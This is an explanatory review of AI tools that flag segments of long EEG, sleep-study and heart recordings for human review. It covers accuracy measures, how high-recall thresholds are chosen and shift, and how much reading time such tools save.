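# AI that flags parts of long clinical recordings for human review: workload, high-recall thresholds and reviewer behaviour

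## Long overnight recordings and the tools that mark parts of them

Flagging tools are programs that search a long clinical recording and mark, or flag, the parts a person should review. Clinics use or are trying them on recordings that last a night or longer, such as sleep studies, video of sleeping patients, multi-day heart traces and electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An event is a finding that matters in the recording, such as an epileptic seizure, a brief epileptic discharge between seizures, a pause in breathing or a run of abnormal heartbeats, and it may last only seconds. The reviewer is the technologist, technician or physician who reads the recording or the flagged parts.

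### Reading a night by hand

Polysomnography (PSG) is an overnight sleep study in which sensors record brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing, blood oxygen and heart rhythm. A technologist divides the recording into 30-second epochs, 960 for an eight-hour night, and labels each as wake, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. The technologist also marks brief awakenings, five types of breathing disturbance and limb movements, following rules from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). *CAISR* (Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that all this takes about two hours for a typical night, while *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights* gives two to three hours for sleep staging. In the three sleep clinics in *Enhanced sleep staging with artificial intelligence*, a technician scores the recording during the night and a senior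 technician reviews and approves the result the next day.

EEG readers look for two main kinds of epileptic event. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, give the usual criteria. A discharge between seizures is sharp or spiky, stands out from the background and often has a slow wave behind it. A seizure on EEG is a run of discharges averaging more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that clearly evolves over at least ten seconds. Finding these by eye means paging through the whole recording. An experienced technologist may spend up to two hours on 24 hours of EEG, and a physician then needs about 15 minutes to finalise the report, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026). *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care* (2026), also from Cleveland Clinic, says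 a continuous EEG study takes even a well-trained specialist about two hours.

### One recording on its way through a tool

An ambulatory EEG, which the patient wears outside the hospital, can run for most of a day. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by da Silva Lourenço and colleagues on 100 such recordings with a mean length of 20.6 hours. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a recording moves from upload to signed report, in a system named AI-HEART. That system handles heart recordings lasting many hours to several days rather than overnight recordings, but an EEG or sleep tool follows much the same sequence.

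AI-HEART first filters out slow drift, high-frequency noise and mains interference. A separate model then classifies short stretches as clean or noisy. The system either excludes noisy stretches from the automatic analysis or shows them to the clinician with a warning. The choice matters to the reviewer because a stretch that the tool skips without a warning looks the same on the worklist as one with no event.

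The software then cuts the signal into slices. Sleep tools use 30-second epochs, and AI-HEART classifies rhythm in ten-second windows. Da Silva Lourenço and colleagues used two-second slices, so a 20.6-hour recording produces about 37,000 if the slices do not overlap.

Current tools usually use a neural network, trained on slices labelled by experts, to give every slice a score between 0 and 1. This score is often read as the probability that the slice contains an event. Ma and colleagues caution against taking it literally, since it depends on the training labels and on how well the developers calibrated the model.

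The threshold is the score above which the tool flags a slice. A lower threshold catches more events but gives the reviewer more false flags. *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow* used the commercial Persyst spike detector and discarded every detection below 0.9, the program's "low sensitivity" setting.

Neighbouring slices then have to be merged into one flag, because a single seizure fills many slices. An isolated high score is often an artefact, so detectors commonly require high scores to persist. The detector in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) reports a seizure only where at least 8 of 10 consecutive slices are positive. For brief discharges, the Persyst program instead groups candidates by the electrode that shows the largest deflection, so the reviewer can go through similar-looking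 ones together.

AI-HEART gives the clinician a worklist that summarises the main findings for each analysed case, and opening a case shows the raw trace and the highlighted segments. In the ambulatory EEG test, the tool produced about 7.1 flags per hour. Over 20.6 hours, that is about 146 two-second flags, or just under five minutes of signal. The review fraction, which is the share of the recording that the tool flags for someone to read, was about 0.4%.

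The clinician confirms, changes or rejects each suggestion. Ma and colleagues want the display to give easy access to the surrounding EEG, the filters and the choice of electrode layout, since a two-second clip can be hard to judge on its own. In AI-HEART, the final report combines the automatic measurements with the clinician's edits and comments, and a log records who changed what. The AI-HEART paper is weak evidence of accuracy because four of its seven authors work for the manufacturer and the test data came from the developers' own pool.

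### What flagging is not

The same kind of model can score a whole night without human review. One example is CAISR (Complete Artificial Intelligence Sleep Report), which Nasiri and colleagues developed on PSGs from 25,749 people. Neural networks assign the sleep stages and find the awakenings, and rule-based programs find breathing events and limb movements. CAISR labels every epoch, whereas a flagging tool would produce a short list of places to check.

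Nasiri and colleagues tested CAISR on three sets of recordings that several experts had scored independently, and they claim that it performed at or above the human level on every task. The evidence for this is strongest for sleep staging. On breathing events in recordings from Stanford, CAISR was on a par with one expert and inferior to two. On limb movements in a Boston set, it agreed poorly with the experts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.40 and 0.52 for limb movements across the Boston and Stanford sets, while the Boston experts agreed with one another at 0.87. But when the team compared CAISR and the experts with a more painstaking set of labels, CAISR reached 0.89 and the median expert 0.41. The team concludes that the experts share systematic errors. That may be right, but members of the team made the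 painstaking labels themselves, so an outside panel would have to repeat the comparison before the result could carry much weight.

A system can also combine autoscoring with flagging. The one in *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* scores the whole night and marks "gray areas" for a sleep technologist to check. These are epochs where the automatic label is uncertain, whether or not they contain anything of medical interest.

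Diagnosing a whole recording is a coarser task than marking parts of it. SCORE-AI, a model developed on 30,493 routine EEGs, classifies a recording as normal or abnormal and assigns it to a broad clinical category. On a multicentre test set described in *Rewiring the brain*, its specificity was 90%, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts, and its sensitivity was 86.7%, compared with their 93.3%. Its classifications can help a department decide which EEG to read first, but they do not give the reader a list of every discharge.

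A live seizure alarm loses most of its value if it comes ten minutes late, whereas a flag for next-day reading can wait until the whole recording is complete. Larsen, Terney and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of nocturnal motor seizures using an audio‐video system*, tested a camera-based system called Nelli that looks for major motor seizures in real time, because an unattended convulsive seizure at night can lead to injury or sudden death. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, a proposed standard for testing seizure detectors, note that alarms meant to trigger prompt intervention may need high accuracy, while later review of a recording benefits from more tolerant rules.

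### Three reading arrangements

In flag-only review, the reviewer sees only the parts of the recording that the tool flagged. In the ambulatory EEG test, for example, one expert read only the flagged two-second slices and then decided whether the recording contained epileptic discharges. This approach could save the most time, but the reviewer can't find an event that the tool fails to flag, so the tool needs to miss very few.

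In full review with marks, the reviewer sees the whole recording with the tool's marks on it. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* reports an experiment close to this. Twelve technicians from one centre scored the same 20 PSGs by hand and then, at least four months later, semi-automatically. Reviewers working this way can in principle find what the tool missed, although the marks may also draw their attention away from the unmarked parts. The tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence is called automation bias, which a later section covers.

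When the tool serves as a second check, a human first reads the recording unaided, then looks again at places the software flagged and the first reading missed. The software cannot influence the first reading, but the extra step adds time. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a narrative review, recommends automated EEG as a second reader, a triage tool or a quantitative assistant, and these arrangements carry quite different risks. A study of a flagging tool has to state which arrangement it tested, because accuracy measured in one does not carry over to another.

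### Systems in use or on trial in 2026

Ma and colleagues name Persyst, Encevis and BESA as commercial EEG programs that some clinics already use as assistants. In one series of 267 long-term recordings, Encevis was highly sensitive but had limited specificity when used alone, so expert review remained necessary. Nelli is a home system with a bedside camera and microphone. In *Automatic classification of hyperkinetic, tonic, and tonic-clonic seizures using unsupervised clustering*, expert annotators reviewed the suspected seizures from Nelli videos.

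AASM's Autoscoring Certification Program, open since April 2026, tests sleep-scoring software against human scorers. The only product listed as certified is EnsoSleep v8.3, from October 2026 to October 2029, for scoring sleep stages, awakenings, breathing events and leg movements. Certification goes further than 510(k) clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The certificate covers the software's agreement with manual scoring, but not how a technologist performs when working from the output.

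Cleveland Clinic has been developing an EEG system with the start-up Piramidal. In the planned central monitoring room, software would monitor hundreds of beds and show suspected seizures on a large screen for a technologist to confirm or reclassify. Each event in the summary report links to the raw trace, so the system combines a live alarm with flags for later reading. As of early September 2026, the hospital was not yet using AI to help review EEGs and hoped for FDA approval in the fourth quarter.

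### Measuring how well a tool flags

All the usual accuracy measures come from one table of counts. The example below uses invented numbers for an eight-hour night of 960 epochs, 40 of which contain part of an event, and a tool that flags 100 epochs.

| | Epoch contains an event | Epoch contains no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 856 | 860 |
| Total | 40 | 920 | 960 |

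- Recall, which clinicians usually call sensitivity, is the share of true events that the tool flags: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that contain a true event: 36 of 100, or 36%.
- Specificity is the share of event-free parts that the tool leaves unflagged: 856 of 920, or 93%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged parts that truly contain no event: 856 of 860, or 99.5%.
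- False flags per hour are the false flags divided by the length of the recording: 64 over eight hours, or 8 per hour.

Almost two out of three flags on this night would contain no event, even though specificity is 93%. Event-free epochs outnumber the others 23 to 1, so even a small percentage of them produces many false flags. The rarity of events also raises the negative predictive value, which would be 920/960, or almost 96%, for a tool that flagged nothing.

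People sometimes confuse these figures when reporting them. Cleveland Clinic reports "90% specificity" for seizure detection in a pilot study, but explains it as nine of ten flagged events being true seizures. That is precision as defined above, and when seizures are rare, 90% precision is a much stronger result than 90% specificity.

Each measure also depends on whether epochs or events are counted, even when the recording and the tool's output stay the same. Suppose the 40 epochs form ten events of four epochs each, and the four missed epochs lie at the edges of events that the tool otherwise caught. Recall is then 100% per event, compared with 90% per epoch. If the four missed epochs made up one whole event, recall per event would be 90%. If the 64 falsely flagged epochs merge into 16 continuous stretches, the reviewer sees 2 false flags per hour instead of 8, and precision with all ten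 events caught is 10 of 26, or 38%.

Specificity has no natural value when counting by event, because there is no natural way to count events that did not happen. Dan and colleagues therefore leave it out and use recall, precision, false alarms per day and the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. They also avoid it for second-by-second counts, because seizures are so rare that almost any detector scores extremely well. Nasiri and colleagues instead define event-free units by the average duration of the event, which makes it possible to calculate specificity, but the result depends on that choice of unit.

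Event counts also need matching rules, and the choice of rules can change the result considerably. The scheme from Dan and colleagues counts any overlap between a flag and a seizure as a detection. It allows 30 seconds of leeway before the seizure and 60 seconds after it, merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits any event longer than five minutes. They call these values somewhat arbitrary, but the splitting rule does prevent a misleading result. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) explains that a detector that predicted seizure continuously would have perfect recall per event and, without splitting, possibly only one very long false detection. Under the five-minute rule, an unbroken flag over eight hours becomes 96 separate flags, nearly all of them false if the patient had one short seizure.

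Scoring rules also differ on whether one flag may count for several events. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on EEG tasks and follows the SzCORE scheme, allows this. Ma and colleagues describe one-to-one matching for brief discharges, in which a flag that spans two neighbouring discharges can match only one, and the other counts as missed.

Counting by recording gives each whole night a single yes or no. The original reports found epileptic discharges in 42 of the 100 ambulatory EEGs, and the expert who read only what the tool flagged identified 39 of those recordings, a per-recording recall of 93%. The expert's conclusion matched the original report in 97 recordings, so the three misses were the only disagreements, and the negative predictive value was 58 of 61, or 95%. These figures measure the tool and its reader together. They can also stay high when many discharges are missed,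 because one convincing discharge is enough to make a recording positive.

All these counts depend on knowing where the true events are, but experts often disagree about both sleep stages and EEG discharges. Researchers therefore often use a vote among experts as the reference standard for scoring both the tool and the reviewer. In *Validation of a Neurophysiological-Based Wearable Device (Somfit) for the Assessment of Sleep*, for instance, three technologists scored every epoch, and the reference stage was the one that at least two of them chose. AASM uses a panel of 14 registered sleep technologists and more than 140 PSGs for its certification. Under a two-of-three rule, a flag on an event that only one expert marked counts as false.

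## How a threshold is set so that few events are missed

Every count in a flagging tool's accuracy table depends on the threshold the developer or clinic chooses. Designers usually set it low and accept that reviewers will have more to read.

### Why designers put recall first

In flag-only review, nobody opens the unflagged epochs, so an event missed there may never be found. A reviewer can dismiss a single false flag in a few seconds, though hundreds of them have other effects, which a later section covers. According to *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a screening system tolerates more false positives to avoid missing events.

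*High‐frequency oscillations after acute hemorrhagic traumatic brain injury* describes a search of scalp EEG for very brief bursts of fast activity, with the detector's thresholds set "to favor sensitivity". One researcher then screened every detection by eye, and a panel of three experts decided which were real.

Products for long recordings use the same approach. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, reviewers used a seizure detector to reduce the amount of EEG they had to read from an electrode under the skin. The detector was set to high sensitivity, which in an earlier group of patients caught 86% of seizures with 2.4 false detections per day. The trial protocol *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* describes a similar detector with 89% sensitivity and 5.5 false positives per 24 hours,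 measured in nine people. Technicians will remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician sees anything.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose the tool gives an epoch a probability p of containing an event. Let m be the cost of missing an event and c the cost of a needless look. If the tool leaves the epoch unflagged, the expected cost is p × m. If it flags the epoch, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × c is no larger than p × m, which rearranges to:

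p ≥ c / (c + m)

If the harm of a miss, m, is 50 times the burden of a needless look, c, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the tool should flag even an epoch that is 98% likely to contain nothing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that when some errors are worse than others, it can be best to act as if the less probable answer were true. Only the ratio of m to c matters, so a clinic doesn't have to put a value on either. Reading a true flag takes time too, and if that burden is also c, the threshold becomes c/m, which is still 0.02.

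In medicine, the same rule is the decades-old Pauker–Kassirer threshold for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with m and H with c gives the formula above. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reports that clinicians have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. The paper suggests explicitly weighting the harm to reflect the decision-maker's own values. If a clinic counted each needless look double, its threshold would rise from 0.02 to 2/52, or about 0.04.

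The rule also assumes that a decision has the same consequences whatever the probability. This is often untrue for overnight recordings. Missing one of a patient's 200 breathing pauses changes almost nothing in the report, whereas missing the only seizure of the night can change the diagnosis. A single threshold for all patients and events can't reflect both situations.

p must also be a real probability, so about one in 50 epochs scored 0.02 should contain an event. Many models fail this because developers train them on an artificial mix with far more events than a real night contains. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a correction for such a change in mix, and Elkan proves the general formula. If a model trained on equal numbers of epochs with and without events is used on nights where 12 epochs in 960 contain one, an epoch it scores at 0.61 has a true probability of only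 about 0.02. The threshold for a 50-to-1 cost ratio therefore belongs at 0.61 on that model's scale. Thresholds from different programs are not comparable for this reason, and a high one is not necessarily strict.

### One night at three thresholds

The table shows the same tool at three thresholds on an invented eight-hour night of 960 epochs, 12 of which contain an event. The percentages come from unrounded counts.

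| Setting | Events caught (recall) | Specificity | False flags | All flags | Precision | Review fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 9 of 12 | 0.99 | 9 | 18 | 49% | 2% |
| B, lenient | 11 of 12 | 0.90 | 95 | 106 | 10% | 11% |
| C, very lenient | 12 of 12 | 0.70 | 284 | 296 | 4% | 31% |

The reviewer has to look at nine minutes of signal with the strict setting, 53 minutes with the lenient one and almost two and a half hours with the very lenient one.

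Moving from the strict to the lenient threshold catches two more events and adds about 85 false flags, or about 43 for each extra event. Moving from lenient to very lenient catches one more event and adds 190 false flags. A clinic that considers a miss 50 times worse than a false flag should therefore choose the lenient threshold. A clinic looking for a single seizure that would decide whether a patient can drive could reasonably consider a miss more than 190 times worse, and read the 296 epochs.

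The last flags added can be much less precise than the flags overall. At the lenient setting, one flag in ten contains an event. The very lenient setting adds about 191 epochs, and only one of them contains an event. That is about 0.5%, well below the 2% required by the cost rule.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) introduces decision curve analysis, which reduces the comparison to one number, net benefit. For this night, net benefit is the number of events caught minus one-fiftieth of the number of false flags. The strict setting scores 8.8, the lenient setting 9.1 and the very lenient setting 6.3. Flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging every epoch scores −7. Under this analysis, a model is clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it does worse than the better of those two defaults. The lenient setting's small lead over the strict one disappears if the clinic treats a caught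 event as worth 40 false flags instead of 50. Sensible departments could choose different ratios, so a tool that lets each clinic adjust its threshold has an advantage over one with a fixed setting.

### Rarer events, lower precision

Precision also depends on how many events there are to find. At the lenient setting's recall and specificity, if 120 epochs contain an event, as in someone with frequent breathing pauses, the tool produces 110 true flags and 84 false ones, a precision of 57%. With the same recall and specificity, precision falls to 10% with 12 event epochs and to about 1% with one. A healthy sleeper with no events gets 96 flags, all false, which still leaves the reviewer 48 minutes of signal to check.

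The invented night's event rate of 1.25% is realistic for some serious findings. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a majority of reviewers found status epilepticus, a dangerously prolonged seizure state, in eight of 604 EEGs (1.3%). *From prehospital care to the emergency department* reports on Clarity, a program for rapid EEG that raises an alert when its estimate of the time spent in seizure passes a preset level. With that level at 10%, Clarity had 88% sensitivity and 60% specificity for status epilepticus in 353 recordings. At those rates, it would catch seven of the eight cases among the 604 EEGs and raise about 238 false alerts, a precision of 3%. This is an illustration, since Clarity's accuracy might differ in that population.

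Some common summary measures don't reflect how rare events are. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen stretch without one, which doesn't depend on how often events occur. The review *Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG* (2026) describes HEAnet, a detector of epileptic discharges tested on 8,395 hours of EEG from 51 patients. Its AUC was 0.89, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which does reflect rarity, was 0.39. The second figure is more informative for someone who will have to read the flags.

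### Choosing the threshold on labelled recordings

Most developers start from a target recall, such as 95%, rather than from costs. They then choose the threshold that achieves it on labelled recordings that were not used to train the model. If those recordings contain 100 events, the threshold is set at the sixth-lowest event score, so that five events fall below it. The developers should then measure recall again on new recordings, because the threshold is fitted to the quirks of the ones used to set it.

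Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, followed this procedure for heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, using a benchmark of 5,037 alarms, 71% of them false. They chose the highest of 91 candidate thresholds that kept at least 95% of the true alarms in a separate part of the data.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Decoding in Context*, added an optional final step that shifts a frozen model's operating point using only labelled examples. They give seizure detection as an example of a task where higher sensitivity may justify more false alarms.

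Samanta, Mewada and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Calibrated Machine Learning Benchmarks for Large-Scale Multi-Disorder EEG Classification*, sorted whole EEG recordings into eleven groups of neurological disorder. Using thresholds that prioritized sensitivity, they raised recall above 80% for most of the groups and by 15 to 30 points over the default setting for several rare disorders. Recall has to be read alongside specificity, because a program that flagged 80% of recordings at random would also reach 80% recall on average.

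A recall target is hard to verify when events are few. If a tool catches 11 of 12 events, the measured recall is 92%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to almost 100%. Even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true recall of 74%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a developer needs 59 events with no misses, or 93 with one miss. These calculations treat the events as independent, but seizures in one patient tend to look alike, so 59 seizures from five people are weaker evidence than 59 from 59 people.

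A method called conformal risk control builds this uncertainty into the choice of threshold. The formula in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) concerns pixels in medical images, but it also works for epochs in a night. For each of n labelled nights, calculate L, the share of that night's event epochs that a given threshold misses. Then take the highest threshold for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

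where α is the miss rate the clinic will tolerate. The added 1 acts as an extra night on which the tool missed everything. With α at 5% and 100 nights, the average miss rate on the labelled nights can be no higher than about 4%. With 19 nights it must be zero, and with fewer than 19 no threshold passes, however well the tool did. The resulting guarantee covers the average over many nights. A tool could satisfy it while missing half the events on one night in ten.

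A flagging tool is also safer with a limit on the share of events it misses than with a limit on the share of unflagged material that contains events. Syed and Yasaei instead limited the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, which corresponds to one minus the negative predictive value. With a 5% limit, their system silenced 105 of 4,323 true alarms (2.4%) across the repeated tests on their development data. With a 10% limit, it silenced 690 (16%). The two shares differ more when events are rare. On the invented night, the strict setting leaves an event in only 0.3% of the unflagged epochs but misses a quarter of all events.

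Such guarantees need plenty of data. With a 2% limit, Syed and Yasaei found a setting that passed the statistical test in almost none of their runs. They attribute nearly all the failures to too few labelled alarms rather than to the model. Their dataset is large compared with those of overnight recordings, where a whole study may contain a few dozen seizures.

### Why the threshold can slip at a new hospital

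A threshold keeps its recall at a new hospital only if the new recordings resemble those used to set it. Conformal guarantees depend on the same condition, as *Smarter Together* (2025) notes for sleep staging. If the number of events per night changes but events and event-free epochs look the same as before, Elkan's formula can correct the probabilities. In practice, the events and epochs often look different. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, EEG software's performance depends on factors including the electrode layout, the patient's age, the reason for the test and artefacts.

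A threshold can miss more events and raise more false alarms in new patients than in the data used to choose it. In *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, Dana and Ahmed (2026) tested a model that tries to give warning before a seizure starts. They used 24 sets of patient recordings, leaving out one set at a time. Each time, they tried 300 thresholds on data from the other patients and looked for the one that caught the most seizures with no more than one false alarm per hour. The selected thresholds ranged from 0.58 to 0.87. The final configuration caught 93% of seizures at 0.95 false alarms per hour on the tuning data, but an average of 74% at 1.24 per hour on 20 unseen patients. That average excludes four other patients whose recordings had unusual proportions of pre-seizure data.

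Dana and Ahmed conclude that the thresholds were too permissive for new patients. They compared them with thresholds chosen using the test patients' own seizures, which kept false alarms to 0.95 per hour but caught only 61% of seizures. Permissive thresholds explain the extra false alarms but not the fall in recall from 93% to 74%, since a more permissive threshold would have raised recall. The model must also have separated seizures from background less well in new patients, which changing the threshold can't fix.

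The results varied widely between patients, which the averages don't show. The program caught two of seven seizures in one patient and all five in another, and the false alarm rate ranged from 0.52 to 2.01 per hour. Eighteen of the 20 patients had seven seizures or fewer, so the recall for any one of them is a very rough estimate.

A threshold can also fail in part of a recording. At a threshold chosen for high precision, HEAnet's sensitivity fell to 0.06 while patients were awake. A day-and-night ambulatory EEG includes both wakefulness and sleep, and a clinic that tested such a tool only on sleep would not notice the loss.

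As a safeguard, a hospital can check recall on its own recordings before relying on the flags, but this is slow when events are rare. If 1.3% of EEGs show status epilepticus, the hospital would need about 4,500 recordings to find the 59 cases required for the confidence calculation above. Most hospitals will have to pool their data or accept a much less certain estimate of recall. A later section covers how to keep checking the unflagged part once a tool is in use.

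### A sleep apnoea screen tuned for sensitivity

Zhan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening*, tested a high-sensitivity screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the upper airway repeatedly closes or narrows during sleep. The system helps decide who should have a sleep study (polysomnography) rather than marking parts of a recording, but the trade-off between misses and false alarms is the same. One AI model answers seven questions about a photograph of the patient's face and neck. A language model combines the answers with facts such as age, weight and blood pressure history, and gives a yes or no.

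The study covered 642 people from a sleep clinic, 584 with apnoea and 58 without. The system identified 554 of the 584, a sensitivity of 94.9%, and missed 30, while a version that used only the clinical facts missed more than 140. The reported accuracy of 88.5% implies that the system correctly cleared 14 of the 58 people without apnoea, a specificity of 24%.

The sensitivity makes the result look stronger than it is. Of the 44 people the system cleared, 30 had apnoea. Sending all 642 people for a sleep study would have missed no cases and, because 91% of them had apnoea, would have been the right decision more often than the system's. The screen is better than testing everyone only if a needless sleep study is more than twice as bad as a missed case of apnoea. Few clinicians would agree with that, though many of the missed cases may have been mild.

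Apnoea was so common in this group that a negative result could hardly be trusted. Among 1,000 people of whom 200 had apnoea, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 190 correct referrals and about 607 unnecessary ones, but 95% of the people cleared would be free of apnoea. These figures are optimistic, because the system missed more cases among people of healthy weight, who would be more common in a general population.

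The prevalence of apnoea also depends on its definition. Doctors grade it by the apnoea–hypopnoea index, the number of breathing pauses and shallow-breathing episodes per hour of sleep. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI-Based Screening Tools for Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, therefore set out to review accuracy separately for cut-offs of 5, 15 and 30 events per hour. In the cohort that Zhan and colleagues used, 91% had at least mild apnoea and 61% had severe apnoea, so the same screen would have a different precision for each definition.

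The system has no numerical threshold that a clinic could adjust. Its final step is an instruction to weigh the supporting, opposing and uncertain evidence before answering. Removing that step lowered sensitivity from 94.9% to 75.7%. Zhan and colleagues say the system needs calibrated control of its operating point, as well as external and prospective testing, before clinical use.

In a more extreme case, the model in *A Recall-First CNN for Sleep Apnea Screening from Snoring Audio* (2025) had a recall above 90% and an accuracy of 36%. The paper reports that the model's specificity is far lower than that of STOP-Bang, a short questionnaire that typically has a sensitivity of 84–90% and a specificity of 40–60%. On those figures, the questionnaire is the better screen for most purposes, and it needs no recording.

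### Likely events and uncertain epochs

The thresholds above flag epochs by their likely relevance. A sleep-scoring system that marks "gray areas" flags them by uncertainty instead, which selects different epochs. The relevance rule flags an epoch with a 97% chance of containing a seizure, although there is little uncertainty about it. With a threshold of 0.02, it also flags an epoch with a 3% chance, although that epoch has a 97% chance of containing no seizure. Both rules would flag an epoch with a 50% chance.

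Reviewing only the uncertain epochs suits sleep staging better than a search for rare seizures. In sleep staging, every epoch needs a label and the software's label stands unless someone changes it, so the reviewer's time is best spent where that label is most likely to be wrong. *Smarter Together* describes a method that can return a set of sleep stages, such as "N2 or REM", when one stage alone would not reach the chosen level of confidence. A technologist could then check the epochs with more than one stage. In a search for rare seizures, a reviewer who saw only the uncertain epochs would never confirm the clearest detections.

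The cost rule can cover both flagging tools and software that may also enter events in the report without human review. If f is the harm of a wrong entry, the reviewer should look at an epoch when p lies between c/m and 1 − c/f. If a miss is as bad as 50 looks and a wrong entry is as bad as 10, that range is 0.02 to 0.90. The software discards epochs below the range and reports events unaided above it. A flagging tool has no upper limit, because a human confirms every event.

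Syed and Yasaei's alarm system has a similar middle zone, suppressing some alarms, retaining others and deferring the rest for review. They trained a separate score for signal reliability, hoping to prevent unsafe suppressions. The score responded when they degraded the signal, but using it did not improve the results they could guarantee. Uncertainty flags can miss events when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives a real seizure a probability of 0.001, neither rule will send that epoch to the reviewer.

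## How much reading time the tools save

Reviewers miss more as they tire during long recordings. According to *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a reader's accuracy can fall sharply after just one capsule endoscopy video, which is filmed by a swallowed camera as it passes through the gut. The paper also cites evidence that physicians miss about 11% of lesions and almost 19% of masses in these videos. Flagging tools are meant to cut reading time and leave the reviewer fresher for the parts that matter.

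Published reductions in reading time range from twofold to 75-fold. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers timed and what they compared it with.

### What workload means

Most studies report reading minutes, the time a reviewer spends on one recording. Others report the review fraction, the share of the recording flagged for review, which the software can calculate without timing the reviewer. A review fraction doesn't convert directly into minutes, because reviewers usually go through flagged material more slowly than they page through a whole recording.

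A hospital pays for all the staff time involved, including preparing and uploading the recording, correcting the software's marks, writing the report and following up findings that nobody would have made without the tool. It may also pay for a second staff member's time to check the flags before the physician sees them.

For EEG, Ma and colleagues recommend measuring several things together: flags per hour, the share of flags that clinicians accept, reject or change, review time, important events missed, and how often the final report or the treatment changes. They also recommend choosing measures that suit the recording. For a 20-minute routine EEG, the number of false flags and the extra minutes they add are easiest to interpret. For a 24-hour EEG, the hourly rate, the clustering of flags and the total review time are more informative.

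### A simple time model

In flag-only review, the time for one recording is roughly

T = F + N × s

where F is the fixed time for opening the recording, checking the patient's history and writing the report, N is the number of flags, and s is the average time per flag. The threshold controls N. On the invented night in the previous section, the three thresholds gave 18, 106 and 296 flags. At ten seconds each, these would take 3, 18 and 49 minutes.

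The table applies the model to an ambulatory EEG with 146 flags. F is 15 minutes, the time Cleveland Clinic says a physician needs to finalise the report. The table compares the results with Cleveland Clinic's upper figure for manual work on 24 hours of EEG, which is 135 minutes (two hours for the technologist plus the same 15 minutes for the physician).

| Seconds per flag | Minutes on flags | Minutes including the report | Reduction from 135 minutes |
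|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 17 | 7.7-fold |
| 5 | 12 | 27 | 5.0-fold |
| 10 | 24 | 39 | 3.4-fold |
| 30 | 73 | 88 | 1.5-fold |

At one second per flag, reading time falls 50-fold, from 120 minutes to 2.4, but total time falls less than eightfold because the report still takes 15 minutes. Even a tool that produced no flags could cut the total only ninefold.

The fixed time also explains why flagging helps less with short recordings. *Moving the field forward* reports that a specialist takes a median of 13 minutes, with a range of five minutes to an hour, to read and report a routine 30-minute EEG. At Cleveland Clinic's pace for long recordings, paging through half an hour would take about two and a half minutes. That would leave roughly ten of the 13 minutes for work that a flagging tool doesn't shorten. This estimate is rough, since specialists probably read a short EEG more closely than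 a long one.

In full review with marks, the reviewer still pages through the whole recording, so the reading time does not fall to N × s. The tool can save only the time spent placing marks by hand, and the reviewer spends some of the saved time correcting wrong marks.

### Day-long EEG

The largest claimed saving comes from *Ultrafast review of ambulatory EEGs with deep learning* (2023), in which da Silva Lourenço and colleagues tested their network on 100 ambulatory EEGs. They conclude that it can cut the time spent on visual analysis by 50 to 75 times "with high reliability". The expert who read the flagged slices spent an average of 2.4 minutes per recording and missed three of the 42 positive recordings.

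The expert spent 144 seconds on about 146 flags, or about one second on each. That is very fast, but possible if the screen shows many slices at once. The task was also easier than writing a full report, because one convincing discharge is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, while describing the discharges means looking at more of them. At five seconds per flag, the same list would take about 12 minutes, still far less than two hours.

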